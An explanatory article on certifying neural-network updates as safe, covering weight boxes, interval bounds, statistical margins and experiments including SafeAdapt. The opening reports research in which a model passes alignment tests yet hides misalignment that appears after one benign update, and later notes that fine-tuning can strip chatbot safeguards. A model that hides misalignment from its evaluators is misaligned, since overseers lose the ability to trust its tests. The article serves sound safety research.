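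Even benign fine-tuning (further training on new data) can remove a language model's safeguards, and testing before release does not rule this out. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) showed that a language model can pass every standard alignment test based only on inputs and outputs, yet become severely misaligned after a single benign update. The capacity to hide such behaviour grew with model size. They conclude that certifying a model requires examining its weights, the update rule or its behaviour after an update.

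Most existing defences discourage harmful changes but do not rule them out. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026), for example, compares four ways of regularising fine-tuning, including penalties for moving away from a safe reference model. A company that relies on such a method must still retest the model after every update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also mention US Food and Drug Administration guidance that lets manufacturers plan updates to the models in medical devices if they can show in advance that the updates will be safe.

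### What counts as a safe update

The requirement is that a score, where lower is better, must average at most δ over the old task's data. In the experiments the score is one minus accuracy, so δ = 0.1 means an accuracy of at least 90%. An update method is δ-safe if it keeps the average within this limit no matter which new dataset it trains on.

The definition sets no requirement for performance on the new task, because an adversary might have chosen the new data. A method can satisfy the definition only if the original network meets the limit, since the new dataset might be empty. If the original network does meet it, a method that never changes the weights is safe in this sense.

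A locally invariant domain (LID) is a connected region of weights that contains the current ones and in which every network meets the limit. Any update method that stays inside an LID is δ-safe. The current weights alone form an LID, but it allows no learning, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest one. They argue that if one safe region contains another, the larger region's best solution to a new task is at least as good as the smaller region's.

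### Maximising the size of the box

Nobody can search over regions of every possible shape, so the method needs a simple family of shapes. The theory allows boxes or zonotopes, which are polytopes that can lean and so record some relations between weights. The algorithm in the experiments uses boxes. Interval bound propagation with the centre-radius rule then bounds the average score over the box, and the problem becomes

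maximise the size of the box, subject to: interval bound on the average score ≤ δ.

The bound is sound, so any box that satisfies this constraint is an LID, though a larger safe box may exist.

A standard way to handle such a constraint is to put a price on breaking it. The price is called a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the method works with the single expression

size + λ × (δ − interval bound on the average score).

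It alternates between two steps. The first raises λ if the bound exceeds δ and lowers it otherwise, but never below zero. The second moves the ends of all the intervals in the direction that increases the expression. A further correction keeps the current weights inside the box. (The published update formulas have the opposite signs, which would suit the negative of this expression. Applied to the expression as printed, they would shrink the box.)

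A model with two adjustable weights shows where this leads. Suppose the right class leads by 1 on the only example, and the requirement is a lead of at least 0.5. Moving the first weight by some amount can cut the lead by the same amount, while moving the second cuts it by only a tenth as much. The radii must therefore satisfy

r₁ + 0.1r₂ ≤ 0.5.

If the size is the logarithm of r₁r₂, the largest box has r₁ = 0.25 and r₂ = 2.5, with λ = 4. Widening either interval slightly from there increases the size by λ times the additional fall in the lead. Each weight uses half of the permitted fall, so the weight with a tenth of the influence gets an interval ten times as wide.

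Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues adjust the two ends of each interval separately, which InterContiNet does not do. In the earlier example of a weight that moved to 1.6 inside the interval [0, 2], their method could keep the whole interval if the new task allowed it, whereas InterContiNet could keep at most [1.2, 2].

#### Soft accuracy and the final certificate

Accuracy is hard to optimise because it jumps when an answer changes and is flat everywhere else. The method therefore uses soft accuracy during the search, which is the average probability that the network assigns to the right class. In the running two-layer example, the right class leads by 1.5 at the centre of the box, which gives a soft accuracy of 0.82. The guaranteed lead of 0.705 gives a worst-case soft accuracy of 0.67.

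Soft accuracy cannot fall below zero, so one example with very loose bounds cannot dominate the average as it can with cross-entropy. Like worst-case cross-entropy, it also limits how many examples go uncertified. An uncertified example has a worst-case soft accuracy of at most a half, so if the average is s, at least a fraction 2s − 1 of the examples are certified, or 80% when s is 0.9.

The alternating steps can overshoot, so the last box may violate the constraint. After the search, the method computes a separate certificate for the box using ordinary accuracy, and the guarantee comes from this certificate.

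### Clamping updates and adding tasks

To apply an update safely, the method clamps every weight to its interval, as in the projection described earlier. It can do this once, after the whole update, or after every gradient step. The two options are equally safe, but clamping after every step lets training search for good solutions inside the box. Neither requires changing the training algorithm.

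The box must contain every weight that can change, and clamping the gradients instead of the weights would not be enough. Several continual learning methods store gradients from old examples and remove the part of each update that would raise the old loss. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) describes a Mistral language model run in which all 128 updates met these stored constraints. The model learned the new task to 94.3% but lost all 23 of the old answers it had given correctly. These constraints depend on the slope of the loss for a few stored examples, and that slope can change as the weights move. A weight box instead limits the total movement since certification.

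For a sequence of tasks, the method trains inside the current box, computes a new box for the task it has just learned and keeps the intersection of the two. Suppose a weight had the interval [0.2, 0.8] and training on the second task moved it to 0.7. If the second task's box allows [0.5, 1.1], the weight's interval becomes [0.5, 0.8]. This interval must contain 0.7, because clamping kept the weight within [0.2, 0.8] and the search built [0.5, 1.1] around its trained value. The same holds for every weight, so the intersection always contains at least the current network.

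If each task's region surrounds its own separate solution, the regions may not overlap. *Effect of Spherical Parameter Space on Number of Non-Forgetting Tasks and Capacity* (2026) studies randomly placed solutions, each with a ball of acceptable weights around it. In very high dimensions, the balls almost certainly share a point if the number of tasks stays below a limit that depends on the size of the smallest ball.

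Using the current weights avoids that problem, but if training inside the old box cannot reach the required accuracy on the new task, that task has no LID and the algorithm stops. The intersection can also contain almost nothing besides the current weights.

### The largest box is rarely the most useful

The argument for the largest region applies only when one region contains the other, and boxes of different shapes usually don't contain each other. In the two-weight example, suppose a second task requires the first weight to move by 0.4. The largest box allows it to move only 0.25. A box with radii of 0.45 and 0.5 has less than half the area, but it contains the solution and is just as safe, since 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

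The search had this problem on real data. The box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but boxes from early in the search gave the best accuracy on the second task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues infer that the search gives wide ranges to weights that barely affect the output and almost freezes the weights that affect it most. The same thing happens in the two-weight example.

#### Checkpoints

Their simplest remedy is to stop the search early and save boxes along the way. Saving a box every 20 steps of a 200-step search, as on Split MNIST, gives ten boxes. The method certifies each box separately, so when a later update arrives, it can safely clamp the weights to either the nearest box or the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch of new data.

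#### Freezing weights and looking ahead

The search can also hold some weights fixed. These weights can't reduce the lead, so the others can account for all of the permitted fall. In the two-weight example, fixing the second weight raises the largest safe radius of the first from 0.25 to 0.5.

The difficulty is knowing which weights to fix. One option is to fix those that matter most for the old task, on the assumption that the new task can use the others. A better option, if the developer has a small sample of data like that of the next task, is to estimate which weights that task needs and leave those free. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this and call the sample a lookahead buffer. A hospital, for example, might know which diseases it will add to a diagnostic model next. If the estimate is wrong, the box becomes less useful but remains safe, because its certificate depends only on the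 old task.

They tested both options on two tasks of Split MNIST in the class-incremental setting, with 15 runs each. Without freezing, accuracy on the second task was only 0.20. The table shows the results with lookahead data and two standard estimates of a weight's importance.

| Share of weights frozen | Second-task accuracy, synaptic intelligence | Second-task accuracy, Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
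| 50% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 82.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 85% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Freezing 82.5% of the weights raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.73, but the peak is narrow. Results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.15 at the peak. A developer would have to find the right share of weights to freeze without access to the full second task. Without lookahead data, the best accuracy was 0.39, with 5% of the weights frozen.

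#### A less committed starting network

Another remedy changes the network before searching for a box. In the class-incremental setting, a network trained only on the first two digits confidently labels every other image as one of them. Learning to give any other answer may then require a larger weight change than the box allows. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore feed random noise through the network during training and penalise it for favouring any class on that noise. This makes the network less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so a smaller weight change can teach it a new class.

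### From certified examples to future data

InterContiNet's guarantee covered only its training examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues extend theirs to future data from the same source, but with a small probability of error.

Once someone has fixed a box, each example either passes the certification test or fails it. If N new examples are independent draws from the task's data, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share that pass can exceed the true share for the whole source. With probability at least 1 − β, the excess is no more than

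margin = √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

For 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and ln(1/β) is about 3.0. The margin is √(3.0/2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, with 1,000 examples and 1.2 points with 10,000. If 900 of 1,000 examples pass, every network in the box has a true accuracy of at least 86.1%, with 95% confidence. They also give Chebyshev's inequality, which is more general but would need margins of up to 7.1 and 2.2 points.

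Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues derive the margin for the score of a single updated network. This section applies it to the certification test, so that it covers all the networks in the box, because an example that passes the test passes for every one of them.

#### Why the sample must be fresh

The inequality holds only if the examples did not influence the choice of box. Suppose the search tries many boxes that each have a true certified share of 80%. On a sample of 100 examples, the measured share will typically differ from 80% by about four points. A search that uses this sample to choose a box will tend to pick one whose measured share is above 80%. With a single example, the search could expand the box until that example only just passes, which would prove almost nothing about other examples.

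An example is therefore unsuitable if the search for the box used it, even if the network's training did not. The published pseudocode passes the same task data to the training step and the search, with no separate step that uses fresh data. A certificate computed on those data is a valid proof for those examples, but the margin above does not extend it to future ones.

Saving several boxes also requires a wider margin if they share a certifying sample. If each of ten boxes has a 5% chance of a misleading certificate, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 50%. Allowing each box only a 0.5% chance restores 95% confidence overall and raises the margin for 1,000 examples from 3.9 to 5.1 points. Similarly, for a sequence of five tasks, 99% confidence for each would give 95% for all five, with a margin of 4.8 points.

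Even a correct margin covers only data from the original source, so the certificate does not apply to images of the old task that later come from a different camera.

### Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10

In the MNIST experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a whole network, with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. Even without pooling, such a network has fewer than 70,000 weights, less than a sixth as many as InterContiNet's MNIST network. In each of the 100 runs, they randomly paired each odd digit with an even one. They compared their method with ordinary training, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), Learning without Forgetting and InterContiNet.

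In the task-incremental setting, all the continual learning methods learned new digits without forgetting the old ones. In the other two settings, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. The LID method was competitive with the alternatives in both, and it retained the first task better in the domain-incremental setting. Its certified floor was lower than its actual accuracy, as expected of a worst-case bound. InterContiNet's floor was very close to its actual accuracy, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues interpret as a sign that its box had collapsed and left little room to learn.

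The comparison may understate InterContiNet's performance. Its learning rates for the radii were 100, 1,000 and 1 in the three settings, the same values that Wołczyk and colleagues had tuned for a much larger fully connected network. InterContiNet is so sensitive to these rates that it might do better with new ones, although that sensitivity is also a drawback.

The LID method was also faster than InterContiNet. In the two-task timing test mentioned earlier, it took 43 seconds on average, 27 more than ordinary training. Computing the box took 13 of those extra seconds, so clamping and choosing between saved boxes took about as long.

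#### Keeping some old data

If old examples are still available, the method can replace a box that has become too tight. When accuracy on a new task falls short of a target, it draws 200 stored examples per old task and computes a new box around the current weights. In the class-incremental setting, with 15,000 stored examples (a quarter of the MNIST training set), it did better than A-GEM, which uses stored examples to correct each gradient. Storing examples made little difference in the task-incremental setting, which was already easy.

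The new box can extend beyond the old one, so its safety depends on the new certificate. With 200 fresh examples per task, the Hoeffding margin would be 8.7 points. Reusing the examples used to find the box would give no valid margin.

#### A frozen backbone on CIFAR-10

For Split CIFAR-10, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained all of a ResNet-18 on the first task and then froze everything except the final linear layer. The frozen part, called the backbone, turns each image into 512 numbers, or features, which the final layer, called the head, uses to classify the image. With ten classes, the head has 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million weights.

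The paper's main text and appendix give different details. The appendix describes the head as a small multilayer network instead of a single linear layer. The main text assigns the ten classes to five tasks at random, while the appendix lists four hand-picked pairs of an animal and a vehicle, such as cat and truck. CIFAR-10 has only four vehicle classes, so a fifth such pair is impossible.

In the domain-incremental setting, where the network had to tell animals from vehicles, the LID method was consistently more accurate than the others. Its certified lower bound on accuracy was below the accuracy the other methods achieved, but those methods provide no guarantee. All methods performed poorly in the class-incremental setting, although the LID method retained accuracy on the first task much better.

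### Linear heads on language-model embeddings

The experiments on language models also certified only a head. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier uses that list to decide, for example, whether the text is hateful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left five embedding models unchanged, including OpenAI's 3-large and Voyage-3, and trained a classifier for each on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. They computed boxes that guaranteed a minimum accuracy on Jigsaw, averaged over the two classes so that the more common one could not dominate. They then trained each classifier on five other hate-speech datasets while clamping its weights to the boxes.

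The certified floors on Jigsaw were well above trivial levels and often guaranteed that the classifier kept much of its accuracy. The constraint sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new datasets. Results were similar in a second set of experiments, which involved classifying the sentiment of short texts as negative, neutral or positive while moving between eight languages.

The comparison with EWC is hard to interpret because the plots compare all five embedding models with a single EWC line, which uses M2-BERT for hate speech and Voyage-3 for sentiment. A score above that line may therefore come from a better embedding model, and only results for the same model compare the two methods fairly.

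The table shows what was inside the box in each experiment. The weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes, assuming 3-large's output of 3,072 numbers per text for the last two rows.

| Task | Part of the network in the box | Approximate weights in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | whole network, three layers | under 70,000 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | final linear layer of ResNet-18 | 5,000 |
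| Hate speech, two classes | linear classifier on frozen embeddings | 6,000 |
| Sentiment, three classes | linear classifier on frozen embeddings | 9,000 |

### Are arbitrarily large models covered?

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that their method can accommodate arbitrarily large foundation models because it does not depend on how the original weights were trained. The procedure can indeed search for a box around a network of any size. Each step of the search needs new bounds, which take up to about four times as much computation as a forward pass, and a box that passes the final certification is safe. But the box may be too narrow to allow any useful update, and they acknowledge that in deep networks the early layers may effectively freeze. They refer readers to Appendix C for a systematic discussion of this problem, but the appendix covers only the noise technique described above.

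The language-model experiments do not test this problem, because a linear head has no depth. Its inputs are fixed numbers and each logit has its own weights, so there is no wrapping effect or dependency problem, and interval arithmetic gives the exact worst case for every example. Batch normalisation inside a frozen backbone is harmless too, if its stored averages stay fixed.

A rough calculation shows how much easier this makes learning. If an embedding has 3,072 numbers and a length of 1, their absolute values add up to about 44. If every weight of a two-class head can move by up to r, the lead on a text can change by up to 88r, so r must stay below about 0.011 to protect a lead of 1. The same movement can also change the lead on an unrelated new text by about 1, so looseness in the bounds takes away none of the room to learn, whereas it took away almost all of it in the earlier estimate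 for a layer followed by three others.

A certified head also protects much less than a certified model, because fine-tuning the backbone can change every feature, and the certificate then no longer applies. Fine-tuning that removes a chatbot's safeguards usually changes its internal layers, and the harm appears in the text it generates. These experiments certified only the accuracy of classifiers, so they don't show whether a weight box could preserve a chatbot's refusal to help with dangerous requests.

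### Safe actions in small grid worlds

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), a follow-up, again certified whole networks, but only small ones. It applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy learns to choose actions that earn rewards. The policy must never prefer an unsafe action in the first task, whatever it learns in the second.

Someone must first label the unsafe actions, such as stepping towards a hole in the ice. The method then lists every state where at least one action is unsafe. Because the list is complete, the certificate needs no statistical margin, but it assumes the policy always takes its highest-scoring action.

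Several actions may be safe in the same state, so the search uses their total probability as its score. A total above one half doesn't guarantee that the policy chooses a safe action. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and the unsafe one has 0.39, the safe total is 0.61 but the policy chooses the unsafe action. With M safe actions, a total above M/(M + 1) guarantees a safe choice, because the most likely safe action then has a probability above 1/(M + 1) and the unsafe actions together have less than that. With two safe actions, the threshold is two thirds.

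Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in two games. In Frozen Lake the policy crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Poisoned Apple it collects good apples and avoids bad ones. In the second task, the holes or apples are in different places. The table gives means over ten runs after training on the second task.

| Game | Method | Risky first-task states handled safely | First-task reward | Second-task reward |
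|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | no protection | 88% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | no protection | 49% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 79% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | no protection | 93% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 93% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

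SafeAdapt kept every risky state safe. It didn't reduce performance on the second task on the smaller grids, and reduced it modestly on the largest. But the certificate covers only safety, so the policy can still get worse at the first task. In Poisoned Apple, the first-task reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91 after the update, the same as with no protection. The policy still avoided the poisoned apples but missed many of the good ones it had collected before.

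Frozen Lake is also an easy test because the policy's input, unlike in Poisoned Apple, includes a marker for the current task. If part of that marker is zero throughout the first task, the weights attached to it cannot affect first-task behaviour, so the search can make their intervals arbitrarily wide. Training on the second task can then change these weights freely.

The policies had two hidden layers, with 64 units each in Frozen Lake and 256 each in Poisoned Apple. The larger network had about 73,000 weights. Anisimov and colleagues warn that interval bounds may make the safe region too conservative for larger networks, and that listing every risky state is possible only when the number of states is finite.
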